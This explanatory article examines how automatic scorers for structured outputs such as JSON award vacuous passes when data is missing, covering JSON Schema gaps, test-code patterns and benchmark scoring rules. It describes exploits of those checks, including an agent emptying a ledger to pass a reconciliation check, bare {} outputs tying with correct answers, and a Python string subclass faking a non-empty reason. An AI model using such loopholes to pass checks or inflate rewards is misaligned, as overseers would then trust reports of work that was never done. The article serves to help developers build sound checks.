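# Vacuously satisfied checks in automatic scoring of structured outputs

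## When a check passes because there is nothing to test

A vacuous pass occurs when an automatic test passes because the thing it should have tested is missing. For example, an invoice with no line items satisfies the rule "every line item has a price", since no item breaks it, so the check passes. Logicians have long known this pattern, and engineers who verify hardware and software study it as "vacuity". It matters for language models because developers grade much of the models' output by running many small tests and adding up the passes. They use the totals to rank models on benchmarks and as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is the number that training is meant to increase.

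### What a scorer does with an output

Structured output is model output that a program can parse, such as a JSON record, a call to a software tool, code, a table or a document with required sections. JSON is a text format that writes data as named fields inside braces and lists inside square brackets. A pair of braces with no fields is also a valid JSON object. A *check* automatically tests one output against one requirement. The *scorer* is the program or judge that runs the checks and combines their results into one number.

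Where a human has written out the right answer, the scorer can compare field by field. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) asked models to turn 35 PDF documents into JSON. Its schema, the formal list of what to extract, sets a measure for each field, such as exact match for an identifier, a small tolerance for an amount, or sameness of meaning for a name. A field passes when its score clears a threshold. *ExtractBench* counts validity separately from accuracy, which is useful because in one domain the models produced valid JSON 90% of the time but reached a pass rate of only 12.5%. The training reward in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, is built similarly. It is −0.1 for invalid JSON, and otherwise the square of a field-match score multiplied by a factor that depends on whether the JSON fits the schema.

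Many tasks have no answer key, so the scorer uses a checklist of requirements that any good output should meet. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a training method built on such checklists, has a language model judge each item yes or no and averages the verdicts, so a response that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3. Vacuous passes are mainly a risk with checklists. An answer key shows that the invoice had two lines, but a check that works on the output alone cannot distinguish a line the model dropped from one that never existed.

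### Why "if" and "every" hold of nothing

Many checks have the form "if A then B", such as "if a subtotal is present, it equals the sum of the lines". In classical logic, the truth of such a sentence depends only on whether A and B are true.

| A | B | If A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

In the truth-functional theory of conditionals, "if A, B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* calls this theory "logic's first surprise" and explains it with the sentence "if it's a square, it has four sides", said of a figure nobody has seen. The sentence is true whether the figure turns out to be a square (both parts true), an oblong (only the second part true) or a triangle (neither part true). A conditional can therefore be true with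 any of these three combinations. If the truth of the parts settles the truth of the whole, every conditional with one of these combinations must be true.

The point is easier to see with a general claim. In *Just a little more on the conditional*, Smith borrows an example from fellow textbook writer Tim Button. Lara has drawn a grey circle, an uncoloured circle and an uncoloured shape that is not round. The claim "if any shape is grey, it is circular" is clearly true of her drawing. It combines three conditionals, one for each shape, and two of them are about shapes that are not grey. Those two must count as true, because otherwise an uncoloured shape would refute a claim about grey ones.

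"Every x is P" is also a bundle of conditionals: for each thing, if it is an x, then it is P. If Lara's grey circle is erased, every conditional in the bundle has a false first part, so the claim is still true. Looking for a counterexample gives the same result. "Every line has a price" is false only if some line lacks a price, so it is true of an invoice with no lines. "No line has a price" is also true of that invoice, for the same reason.

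Programming languages follow the rule. Someone on a Java developers' mailing list asked whether the "all match" operation should return true for an empty sequence, and "any match" false. Goetz (2012) replied in *Behavior of allMatch, anyMatch and noneMatch for empty Stream* that both values are correct, because "all" is a universal claim, which an empty collection can satisfy, while "any" is a claim that something exists.

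The table is a convention, though, and philosophers dispute it as an account of ordinary speech. It makes "if she touched the wire, she got a shock" true whenever she didn't touch the wire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* describes an alternative that de Finetti proposed in 1936, which treats a conditional like a bet. Someone who bets that a card is a king if it is a club neither wins nor loses when the card is a heart. A third value, "void", therefore replaces "true" in the bottom two rows. Psychologists call this the "defective" truth table, and *People Like Logical Truth* describes it as the pattern expected if people judge a conditional by supposing its first part and then asking about the second.

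A scorer that can return only pass or fail cannot record that a check had nothing to test. Its programmer uses the classical truth table, often without noticing the choice, so the scorer records a pass. This does no harm in a mathematical proof, where nobody is rewarded for stating a truth about an empty set, but a scorer awards a point for it.

### Six checks on one invoice

Take an invoice with two lines: 3 units at 20, making 60, and 2 units at 15, making 30. The subtotal is 90, and the customer gets a discount at a rate of 0.10. A model has to turn the invoice into JSON, and a correct answer looks like this:

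```json
{
  "lines": [
    {"description": "Paper", "quantity": 3, "price": 20, "amount": 60},
    {"description": "Ink", "quantity": 2, "price": 15, "amount": 30}
  ],
  "subtotal": 90,
  "discount": {"rate": 0.10}
}
```

Six checks, worth one point each, score the answer without access to the original invoice. The table shows their results for the correct answer, an answer with the second amount misread as 35, and the empty object, `{}`.

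| Check | Needs | Correct answer | 35 for 30 | Empty object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: the output parses as an object | some text | pass | pass | pass |
| C2: every line amount equals quantity times price | a line | pass | fail | vacuous pass |
| C3: if a subtotal is present, it equals the sum of the lines | a subtotal | pass | fail | vacuous pass |
| C4: every line has a description | a line | pass | pass | vacuous pass |
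| C5: if a discount is present, its rate lies between 0 and 1 | a discount | pass | pass | vacuous pass |
| C6: no line is repeated | two lines | pass | pass | vacuous pass |
| **Total** | | **6/6** | **4/6** | **6/6** |

The record with the misreading loses two points because it fails C2 (2 × 15 is not 35) and C3 (60 + 35 is not 90), although the rest of it is correct and usable. The empty object has no lines or subtotal to check, so it passes both checks and ties with the perfect answer.

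The column headed "Needs" lists each check's *precondition*, which is what must be present for the check to test anything. If A(y) is the precondition on an output y and B(y) is the requirement, the check computes "if A(y) then B(y)". A pass is vacuous when A(y) is false. A check is *applicable* in a given case when its precondition holds. On the empty object, only C1 is applicable. The output earns that point, though easily, because a pair of braces does parse as an object.

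Running a check with nothing to test shows whether it can pass vacuously. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses this idea to define vacuity for checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a step. A check that decides a predicate P is vacuous if P(∅) holds, where ∅ is the state in which the agent's work is absent or empty. A short theorem then shows that an agent that deletes the work passes such a check on the first attempt without doing any of the job.

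They had shipped such a check themselves, for a task in which an agent had to repair a ledger that did not reconcile. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both requirements, since zero equals zero and no transaction lacks a category. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but no check enforced this. A reviewer who reads such a check line by line finds nothing wrong, because a correct ledger should meet each requirement. The problem comes from applying "every" to a collection that may be empty.

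∅ has to be chosen with care. C1 passes on the empty object but fails when its own subject is missing, because it tests the text, and an empty text does not parse. For a scorer as a whole, the useful case is the *empty output*, the smallest output the scorer accepts, and its form varies. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, describes a program that verifies published results by recomputing them from an evidence file. An outside engineer declared 9,999 verdicts where the evidence held 3, then replaced the evidence with the word "null". With nothing to recompute, the program found no mismatch and reported a pass. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tested a schema for records of institutional decisions. The schema rejects a record that lacks a required field, so bare braces would fail, but it accepts a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits are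 all present but blank.

An output that is only partly empty can also pass a check vacuously. If the model that wrote 35 also leaves out the subtotal, C3 changes from a fail to a pass, even though the record is now worse.

A check can have nothing to test even when the output is complete. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined hand-written clauses that state which requests a computer system must deny. A clause counts as sound if it covers no request that the system had granted. Twelve of 113 clauses passed because they covered no requests at all. One of them restricted "Registered Private Receivers" in a system whose 16 private receivers were all unregistered. Cases can also go missing before they are counted. Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, reports on a software release pipeline with two tests meant to catch false alarms from a detector. Neither test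 ran because a database was not ready. The pipeline counted violations only among tests that had produced results, so it found none and passed. Builds kept passing this way for about two weeks.

### Weak checks and correct absences

A *weak check* examines the output but is too easy to pass. Suppose the model ignores the invoice and makes one up, with lines of 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 2 = 2, a description for each, a subtotal of 3 and a discount rate of 0.5. No check passes vacuously, but the made-up invoice still scores 6/6 because the checks compare the model's figures only with each other.

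The two failures need different fixes. An *existence requirement*, an added condition that the lines and the subtotal be present, would reject the empty object but let the invented invoice through. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same argument about checks that rely on a value controlled by the party under test, where requiring presence doesn't help because nothing is missing. Catching the invented invoice requires comparing it with the source.

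Weak checks are common and can have high error rates. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) compared weak checks with the true answers for two small language models. They used public unit tests for programming problems, format and domain constraints for logic puzzles, and a language model searching for errors in mathematics. Nearly all rejections were correct, but between about 20% and about 78% of accepted answers were wrong, depending on the benchmark and the model. Acceptance meant only that the check had found no violation. The same is true of a vacuous pass, except that the check had nothing to test.

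A *correct absence* is something that is missing from the output and should be. Many invoices have no discount, so a faithful record of one has no discount either, and C5 passes. C5 tests nothing here, just as it tested nothing on the empty object, but this time the model has made no mistake. The check's result is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the source document. A scorer that required a discount every time would reject faithful records and reward a model for inventing a rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly warn that setting the expected amount too high makes a check reject legitimate work.

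An answer key makes the separation straightforward. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish a field that holds a value, a field explicitly set to null (JSON's word for "no value") and a field missing from the output. The error is an omission if the key has a value but the output lacks the field, and a hallucination if the key has null but the output has a value. A separate benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), requires null for any field that has no value in the document, so the model must mark the absence explicitly.

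When a record doesn't list one of the 12 findings on a chest radiograph checklist, the finding may be absent from the patient's image, or the record may simply leave its status unspecified. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) tested five language-model judges on the same saved records, with and without a sentence stating that any unlisted finding is absent. The judge that had supplied the training reward only partly followed this convention. Writing the absences into the record reduced the growth of one type of judging error for all five judges, with or without the added sentence.

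## How checking code produces passes on missing data

Most checking code reports only failures. A schema validator looks for rules that the output breaks, and a test script stops with an error at the first false condition. If neither finds a fault, the output passes, whether the code examined a hundred values or none. Missing data therefore passes unless the programmer adds a check that the data is present.

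### Schemas that constrain only what is present

Developers usually write the rules for JSON output in a language called JSON Schema. A schema is itself a JSON document, built from keywords that each set one condition. The core specification, JSON Schema (2022), lays down that a document "can only fail an assertion that is present in the schema". Many of the keywords also have no effect when the data they apply to is absent. Here is a plausible first attempt at a schema for the invoice:

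```json
{
  "properties": {
    "lines": {
      "items": {
        "properties": {"description": {"minLength": 1}}
      }
    },
    "subtotal": {"minimum": 0}
  }
}
```

The schema doesn't require an invoice to have a list of lines, a description of at least one character on each line, or a subtotal of zero or more, though a reader will probably assume it does. `properties` applies only to names that occur in both the schema and the output, so it doesn't check `lines` if the output omits it. `items` applies its rule to each element of a list, so an empty list passes. `minLength` checks only text, so it accepts any other value, such as a number or null.

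`maxLength` deliberately ignores values that aren't text. JSON Schema gives the example of a field that may hold either null or text of up to 255 characters. A schema can express this in two short lines because `maxLength` doesn't apply to null. If the keyword rejected everything other than text, null would be invalid even with a `type` that allowed it.

Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2022), in *JSON Schema Validation*, define the keywords that close these gaps. `required` lists the names that an object must contain, `minItems` sets the shortest permissible list, and `type` fixes what sort of value is allowed. A schema writer who leaves out `required` gets the same behaviour as with an empty list of names, and leaving out `minItems` amounts to setting it to 0. The stricter schema is about twice as long:

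```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["lines", "subtotal"],
  "properties": {
    "lines": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 1,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["description"],
        "properties": {
          "description": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1}
        }
      }
    },
    "subtotal": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}
  }
}
```

The first schema accepts every output in the table below, and the second rejects them all.

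| Output | Why the first schema accepts it | What rejects it in the second |
|---|---|---|
| `"no invoice"` | `properties` has no effect on text | outer `type` |
| `{}` | neither name is present | outer `required` |
| `{"lines": "none", "subtotal": 90}` | `items` has no effect on text | `type` of `lines` |
| `{"lines": [], "subtotal": 90}` | the list has no elements | `minItems` |
| `{"lines": [{}], "subtotal": 90}` | the line has no description to measure | `required` in each line |
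| `{"lines": [{"description": null}], "subtotal": 90}` | `minLength` has no effect on null | `type` of `description` |

None of the three keywords is enough alone. A test file in the Go programming language's code shows that `minItems` with a value of 1 rejects an empty list but accepts an empty string, because the keyword "ignores non-arrays". `required` likewise ignores anything that isn't an object. It also checks only that a property is present, so a description of null passes unless `type` rejects it.

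The list keyword `contains` does fail on an empty list, because it requires at least one element to match a given rule. It works like "any", whereas `items` works like "all". If the schema also sets `minContains` to 0, `contains` passes on an empty list.

### Conditions that nothing triggers

JSON Schema can also state a conditional directly. The following rule asks for a tax number on invoices in euros:

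```json
{
  "if": {
    "properties": {"currency": {"const": "EUR"}},
    "required": ["currency"]
  },
  "then": {"required": ["tax_number"]}
}
```

If the output fails the `if` part, the validator skips `then` and applies `else`. There is no `else` here, so the output passes. That result is correct for an invoice in dollars, but an invoice in euros also passes without a tax number if the model leaves out the currency.

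The `required` line inside the `if` is easy to forget. Without it, an output with no currency satisfies the condition vacuously, because `properties` has nothing to test, so the validator applies `then` and requires a tax number. JSON Schema's official guide uses this behaviour to set a default country. In its example, an address with no country passes with the postal code 20500 and fails with the Canadian code K1M 1M4.

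The same omission can also make a schema reject outputs that should pass. A newer text of the specification, IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), illustrates `if` with two rules, one for Canadian postal codes and one for American ones. Neither rule's condition requires a country to be present, so both conditions pass vacuously for an address without a country, and both patterns apply. No postal code fits both patterns, so the validator rejects every such address that has a postal code. It accepts the address if the postal code is also missing, so a model could avoid the rejection by leaving out more data.

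The specification isn't about to change on these points. The IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, has taken over revising it, and the July draft, *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), warns implementers not to adopt it yet in place of the established versions. The later IETF text rewords the rules for `properties` and `items` but keeps their behaviour on absent data. It uses the phrase "vacuously accepts" for a `uniqueItems` keyword whose value is false.

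A related gap concerns `format`, which marks text as a date, an email address and so on. Wright and colleagues require validators to leave format checking off unless the user turns it on. Even then, by default, a validator may implement any format as a test that always returns true, so an output with the date "soon" can pass. Here the test is missing rather than the data, but the pass looks the same in the results.

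### How real schemas use these keywords

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected about 10,000 schemas from public code repositories, software configuration files and similar sources. They used the schemas to compare programs for constrained decoding, which block a language model from choosing any next piece of text that would break the schema. During cleaning, they removed schemas that lacked meaningful constraints, calling them effectively "empty". The benchmark's main measure gives a program credit for a schema if the model's output validates against it. Every JSON output validates against a schema with no constraints, so including one would add a success to each program's count without providing information about any of them.

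That filter removes schemas that accept everything. It doesn't remove schemas like the first one above, which has real constraints that don't apply to an empty object. The keyword counts that Geng and colleagues report give a rough idea of how common those are. Of 10,206 schemas, 7,473 use `required`, so more than a quarter never use it to make a name compulsory. `items` occurs in 4,703 schemas, but only 1,132 set a minimum or maximum list length. At least three quarters of the schemas with a rule for list elements therefore accept an empty list, unless a rarer keyword such as `contains`, which occurs in 23 schemas, prevents it.

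Most of the schemas describe configuration files, function calls and messages between programs, where an empty list is often the right value and an optional field is meant to be optional, so these figures don't count mistakes. Problems arise when a developer reuses such a schema to score a model. A program that receives an optional field only has to check that the field is well formed if it is present, but a scorer usually has to check whether it should have been present.

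### Loops, filters and skipped fields

JSON Schema has no keyword for arithmetic between fields, so a check such as C2, which compares each amount with quantity times price, needs ordinary code. In Python, the word `assert` stops the program with an error if the condition after it is false, and a test passes if it reaches its end without an error. C2 might look like this:

```python
for line in record.get("lines", []):
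    assert line["amount"] == line["quantity"] * line["price"]
```

The body of the loop never runs on an empty list, so Python never evaluates the assertion. In the first line, `record.get("lines", [])` returns an empty list even if the record has no `lines` at all. Programmers use this default to keep the test from crashing on an incomplete record, but the crash would have been the only sign of the missing data. `record["lines"]` would raise an error on the empty object, but a record with an explicit empty list would still pass.

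The second pattern collects the faulty items and then asserts that there are none:

```python
missing = [line for line in lines if not line.get("description")]
assert not missing
```

Asserting that the list of faults is empty is just as vacuous, since an empty list of lines produces an empty list of faults. This form looks safer than an assertion inside a loop because it always runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote a program to find vacuous tests in their own code, and its first version recognised assertions inside loops but missed this form.

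The researchers also found security tests with the same defect. One checked that no tool offered to an AI agent takes a file path, and another that no tool accepts a user's identity. Both still passed after the researchers disabled the code that registers tools, because there were no tools left to check. A third test scanned a directory for leaked passwords and keys, and passed when the directory was empty.

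In the third pattern the data is there, but a filter or search pattern fails to select it. The next check looks for impossible dates in a document:

```python
dates = re.findall(r"\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}", text)
assert all(is_real_date(d) for d in dates)
```

The check searches an output for dates written like 2026-02-31 and rejects the output if it contains that impossible date. An output that contains "31 February 2026" passes because the search pattern finds no dates in it. Someone looking at the output would see nothing missing. The check's own search produced the empty list of dates, so a test for an empty output would not have prevented the pass.

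The fourth pattern skips a test when a field is absent:

```python
if record.get("subtotal"):
    assert record["subtotal"] == sum(line["amount"] for line in lines)
```

This is C3 in code, with a small extra fault. Python treats zero as false in a condition, so the code also skips the test when the subtotal is 0, even if the lines add up to 90. Writing `if "subtotal" in record` would fix that but would still skip a record with no subtotal. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar skip in a web page checker that was supposed to ensure that every image has a text description for blind users. An image passed if it lacked the attribute that holds the description. The checker's documentation described this behavior, although it defeated the checker's purpose.

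A check can also pass when part of a collection is missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues report three unrelated tasks in which deleting the faulty item counted as repairing it. The items were an objective without a measurable target, a software dependency without a fixed version and a badly worded entry in a project's change history. Each check passed because it examined only the remaining items, which were all fine. In a fourth task, a search for passwords in a configuration file passed once the whole file was gone.

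A check that requires a container can also pass when the container is empty. One checker required seven headings in an operations manual, and it accepted a manual with all seven headings and no text under them because its author had required only that the headings exist.

### The ledger that balanced once emptied

In simplified form, the ledger check from the opening section looks like this:

```python
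assert sum(t["debit"] for t in ledger) == sum(t["credit"] for t in ledger)
assert all(t["category"] for t in ledger)
```

An empty ledger satisfies both assertions, but only the second is a claim about every transaction. Bhardwaj and colleagues also call the first a universal claim, which is slightly imprecise because it compares two totals. It holds because the sum of no numbers is defined as zero. The distinction matters when looking for such checks, because the first assertion contains neither "every" nor "if". Any comparison of sums or counts can pass in the same way, whereas an average would fail with a division by zero.

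If a single transaction causes the imbalance, an agent can pass the check by deleting only that transaction, which makes the ledger balance and leaves the categories of the others unchanged. A rule that the ledger must not be empty would not prevent this, so the repaired check stores the identifiers of the original transactions and asserts that all of them are still present.

The faulty version went out in three releases. The rule against deleting rows appeared only in the agent's instructions. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude more generally that a requirement is enforced only if the check also contains it, because the agent may not follow its instructions. Someone who puts some requirements in the instructions and others in the check may think of them as one list, though the program enforces only those in the check.

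### The citation checker that passed an invented case

In the second case, nothing had to be deleted. Courts have penalised lawyers for filing documents with invented precedents, and one task in Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue had a checker to catch such inventions. American legal citations name a reporter, a series of volumes that publishes decisions. In "500 F.3d 100", 500 is the volume, F.3d is the reporter and 100 is the page.

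The checker worked in four steps:

1. It read a reference file of known reporters.
2. It built a search pattern from the abbreviations in that file.
3. It scanned the document for citations that matched the pattern.
4. It verified each match against the reference file.

Bhardwaj and colleagues gave the checker a document that cited an invented case, *Smith v. Jones*, 500 F.3d 100, and the document passed. The reference file did not list F.3d, so the search pattern could not match the citation. Step 3 therefore returned nothing, step 4 had nothing to verify, and the checker counted the document as valid because it had found no invalid citations.

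The fourth step is sound and would have compared the citation with the reference data if the citation had reached it. The fault is that the checker uses the same file to recognize citations and to decide which ones are good. If a citation names a reporter missing from the file, the checker doesn't recognize it as a citation, so it can never fail the comparison. This makes the checker most lenient on the citations it most needs to catch, since invented citations are more likely than genuine ones to name a missing reporter.

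The documentation also wrongly described the checker as flagging any citation to a case that isn't real. Someone who read only the documentation would have believed this, and the code's four steps look reasonable on their own. To see the problem, a reader has to look at both and ask what happens to a citation outside the list.

A developer can easily build a check that never fails into a scorer for structured outputs. For example, the developer might extract product codes from a model's answer with a pattern generated from the product catalogue, then check that every extracted code is in the catalogue. This check always passes because the pattern doesn't match invented codes, so they are never extracted. To find them, the scorer would need a pattern that matches anything shaped like a product code.

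### Why reading line by line misses the fault

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 faulty checks in their catalogue by running the checks on deliberately altered work. All 47 had already passed review. Each line of the ledger check is true of a good ledger: debits should equal credits, and transactions should have categories. Even a careful reviewer would find nothing to object to, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the missed faults.

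The fault lies in what the quantifier ranges over. Let L be the ledger that the agent hands back and L₀ the set of transactions it received. The programmer meant:

*every transaction in L₀ is still in L, and every transaction in L has a category.*

The code contains only the second half. The programmer thought of L and L₀ as the same, so the first half seemed too obvious to state. Reviewers tend to make the same assumption because they also picture a ledger with entries in it. Checking whether each line is correct will not reveal the missing condition. A reviewer would have to ask which inputs would let each line pass without testing anything.

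Programmers who know about the problem can still write vacuous tests. One that Bhardwaj and colleagues found in their own code was hours old, and its author had spent that day repairing this kind of fault elsewhere. This test exposed the gap in their search program. A common way to assess tests is to break the software deliberately and see whether they detect the change. This method can fail too, because a test still passes if the breakage empties the collection instead of corrupting its contents.

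### When the output supplies the answer

A check can also run on real data and apply a strict criterion yet establish nothing, because the party under test chose the value that the check reads. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this *self-attestation*. In their notation, a check extracts a property f(s) from a subject s and returns Q(f(s)), where Q is the criterion. The check is self-attested if s can set f(s) regardless of whether the property holds. A subject that lacks the property can then pass by setting f(s) to any value that satisfies Q.

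Their clearest example comes from the software that runs their checks. It required every passing verdict to come with a written reason, and it tested this by removing the spaces from both ends of the reason and seeing whether any text remained. In Python, a programmer can define a new kind of text with its own version of that operation:

```python
class Quiet(str):
    def strip(self):
        return "looks-fine"
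```

The software accepted a verdict whose reason, `Quiet("")`, contained no text. It checked the reason by calling the value's own `strip` method, which returned "looks-fine".

Another example involved a program that installs a software package. It failed on many systems because the operating system forbids the kind of installation it attempted. Its test had still been passing because the test replaced the real system with a stand-in that reported success for every installation. After the researchers rewrote the test to examine where the program tried to install the package, five of seven cases failed on the old version, while the original assertion still passed. In the third example, a log recorded which check had decided each verdict, but the software read the check's name from the check itself, and that name could be false.

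Requiring a value to exist would not have helped, because even the empty reason registered as non-empty. The remedy is to read a value that the subject cannot influence. For the written reason, that meant calling Python's built-in `strip` directly. For the log, it meant recording which check the software had started, which was information the software already had. Bhardwaj and colleagues found these three cases in an audit by AI agents that had not written the code. They do not estimate how often the fault occurs and report only that it appeared in three parts of the system that share no code.

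The two faults can meet in a single scorer. Suppose a developer has learned that an invoice with no lines passes too easily and adds a test for the expected number:

```python
assert len(record["lines"]) == record["line_count"]
```

An output with `"lines": []` and `"line_count": 0` passes. The developer has added a check that the lines exist, but it takes the expected number of lines from the output of the model under test. That number has to come from somewhere the model can't write to, such as the source invoice or, as in the repaired ledger check, a list stored before the agent began.

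## How vacuous passes raise a total score

Vacuous passes raise a total score most when many checks had nothing to test and the output did badly on the rest.

### The size of the inflation

Suppose a scorer runs n checks on an output, k of them are applicable, and the output passes s of those k. The other n − k checks pass vacuously. If the scorer counts every pass, the total is

*(s + n − k) / n*

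The applicable checks alone give s/k. Subtracting this from the total gives the inflation:

*((n − k) / n) × (1 − s/k)*

The first factor is the share of checks that tested nothing, and the second is the failure rate on the rest. Inflation is therefore largest when an output leaves out a lot and gets much of what it includes wrong.

If a model returns no lines, no subtotal and a discount rate of 1.5 for the invoice in the opening section, the output parses, so it passes C1. It fails C5 because 1.5 isn't between 0 and 1. The other four checks apply only when there is a line or a subtotal, so they pass vacuously. With n = 6, k = 2 and s = 1, the total score is 5/6, or 0.83, while the score on the applicable checks alone is 0.50. The formula gives the same difference, 4/6 × 1/2 = 0.33.

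| Output | k | s | All passes counted | Applicable checks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One amount misread (35 for 30) | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Same misreading, subtotal left out | 5 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Only a discount rate of 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Empty object | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A record with one wrong amount scores below a fragment that contains only an impossible discount. Scoring only the applicable checks reverses this order. The total equals 1 − (k − s)/n, where k − s is the number of failures, so only failures lower it. The misread record has two failures and the fragment has one.

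Whole models can change places in the same way, because they differ in how much they leave out. If every model had the same share of vacuous checks, the scores would move closer together but keep their order. With half the checks vacuous, for example, a gap of 10 points would shrink to 5. Suppose instead that model A fills in everything and passes 80 of 100 applicable checks, so its total and its pass rate on applicable checks are both 0.80. Model B leaves out so much that only 40 of the 100 checks apply, and it passes 30 of them. Its pass rate on those is 0.75, but the 60 vacuous passes raise its total to 0.90, above A's. Readers can't detect this from a leaderboard that prints only the totals, because they would also need k.

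The last row of the table shows a limitation of s/k. The empty object passes the only check that applies to it, so its inflation is zero by the formula and both of its scores are perfect. Leaving out the subtotal also raises the misread record's s/k from 0.67 to 0.80. The ratio excludes vacuous passes but doesn't penalize missing content, which is one reason developers have tried other ways of scoring an inapplicable check.

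### Zero divided by zero

When no check applies, s/k becomes 0/0. The same problem arises in the standard measures for comparing an output with an answer key. *Precision* is the share of the predicted items that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the expected items that the model found. If TP is the number of correct predictions, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number of expected items that the model missed, then

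*precision = TP / (TP + FP)*

*recall = TP / (TP + FN)*

*F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)*

Precision is 0/0 when the model predicts nothing, and recall is 0/0 when the answer key is empty. F1, which combines the two, is 0/0 only when both conditions hold.

Perfect precision means that every predicted item is correct, which is also true of an empty prediction. Setting an empty prediction's precision, 0/0, to 1 is therefore a vacuous pass. A reference manual on CRAN, the R package archive, notes the disagreement about precision when recall is zero and there are no false positives yet: "some say it should be 0, others say 1, others say undefined".

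Most common libraries default to 0 or "undefined". In Python, scikit-learn's *f1_score* returns 0 with a warning, but the user can change this to 1 or to "not a number", which the library leaves out of averages. Its precision function has the same settings. Lightning AI's *Precision* also returns 0 and warns that this can affect the overall figure, and an F1 function in PyTorch turns an undefined result into 0. In R, tidymodels returns a missing value for precision, and when it averages over several classes, it drops the undefined ones with a warning. For recall, the warning in tidymodels (2025) also reports how many items the model predicted in each class where the key expected none, so users can tell a correct absence (zero) from an invention (one or more).

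None of these defaults suits every case. Suppose an invoice has no discounts and the model lists none. F1 is then 0/0. A default of 0 gives this correct output the same score as one with an invented discount, which has an F1 of 0. Setting the value to 1, or leaving the case out of the average, avoids scoring the two outputs the same.

Now suppose the document does contain what the model left out. A model has a precision of 0.9 on dates and 0.5 on amounts, for an average of 0.7. If it stops predicting amounts, the average becomes 0.95 when 0/0 counts as 1, 0.9 when the library drops the undefined class, and 0.45 when 0/0 counts as 0. Recall and F1 on amounts fall to 0 in all three cases, because the answer key contains amounts, so neither denominator is zero. A benchmark that reports F1 or recall will therefore show the omission, but one that reports only precision may give the model a higher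 score.

### Credit for a blank field

Business forms have many fields that people leave blank, so an extraction benchmark needs a rule for them. *ExtractBench*, the one with 370 business documents rather than Ferguson and colleagues' 35, gives credit for a correct blank. Its scorer breaks the output into cells, one for each single-value field and one for each field within a repeated record. It calculates precision, recall and F1 over the cells of each document, then averages the documents. These are its rules:

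| Answer key | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| value | same value | correct in precision and recall |
| value | different value | miss in both |
| value | null, or no such key | miss in both |
| null | null, or no such key | correct in both |
| null | value | miss in both |
| records | some records missing | their cells are misses in recall only |
| records | extra or duplicate records | their cells are misses in precision only |
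| null or empty list | empty list or null | no cells |

If a schema has 50 single-value fields and 40 of them are blank in the document, an empty object gets precision, recall and F1 of 0.80. The scorer treats each missing key as null, so it counts 40 cells as correct and 10 as wrong. Long lists reduce the effect. If the document also had a list of 20 records with five fields each, the empty object's precision would stay at 0.80, but its recall would fall to 40/150 and its F1 to 0.40.

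These 40 points are correct absences rather than vacuous passes, because the scorer compares each blank with the key and finds that they agree. They raise the total in the same way, though. If a model leaves blank every field that is blank in the key, its score is a weighted average of its accuracy on the filled fields and 1. On this form, a model that reads only half of the ten real values correctly scores 0.90.

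The benchmark's stated reason is that a system "cannot be hurt by faithful nulls". This aim is sensible because the typical error on dense forms is to invent a value for a blank field. But a scorer can avoid penalizing faithful blanks without giving credit for them. It could leave out every cell where the key and the output are both blank, as *ExtractBench* already does with empty lists, and count an invented value against precision. The next table compares the two rules on the 50-field form.

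| Output | F1 with credit for blanks | F1 with agreed blanks left out |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 values right, all blanks left blank | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 8 of 10 values right, 10 blanks filled with inventions | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Empty object | 0.80 | 0 |

Both rules penalise a model for inventing a value, and neither penalises it for leaving a blank field blank. The stated reason therefore justifies not penalising blanks, but it doesn't show whether they should earn points.

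There are better arguments for the credit. Recognising that a field is blank takes some skill on a crowded, badly scanned form. Crediting blanks also gives a score of 1 when the model returns an empty form as blank, where the other rule gives 0/0. And a company that loads the results straight into a database may well prefer no data to a record with ten invented values, which is how the first column ranks them. But a program that never opens the document gets the same 40 points. Requiring an explicit null for each blank wouldn't change this, since the program can write 50 nulls without reading anything.

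Most forms in the benchmark are probably not this sparse. Human annotators drew a box around the value for about 84% of the 16,534 field entries they verified on scanned forms, and most of the rest were blank. An empty object would therefore earn well under a fifth of the points if all these fields were pooled, although it would earn more on individual forms with many optional parts. For some unticked checkboxes, the scorer accepts either false or null, so an empty object would earn those points too.

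The rules also treat an empty object very differently from no object, which scores zero for the document. Systems often returned no JSON when the schema was large. Four of the 14 systems returned nothing for any of the 18 bundles of US income tax forms, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0 on all 35 documents whose schemas had more than 150 fields. Under the published rules, a developer could have raised these scores by having the program return `{}` whenever extraction failed.

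### Benchmarks that charge for every omission

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on text, documents converted from images, and meeting transcripts. Its main measure, Value Accuracy, divides the number of exactly matching values by the number of values in the answer key. A missing value still counts in the denominator, so an empty object scores 0.

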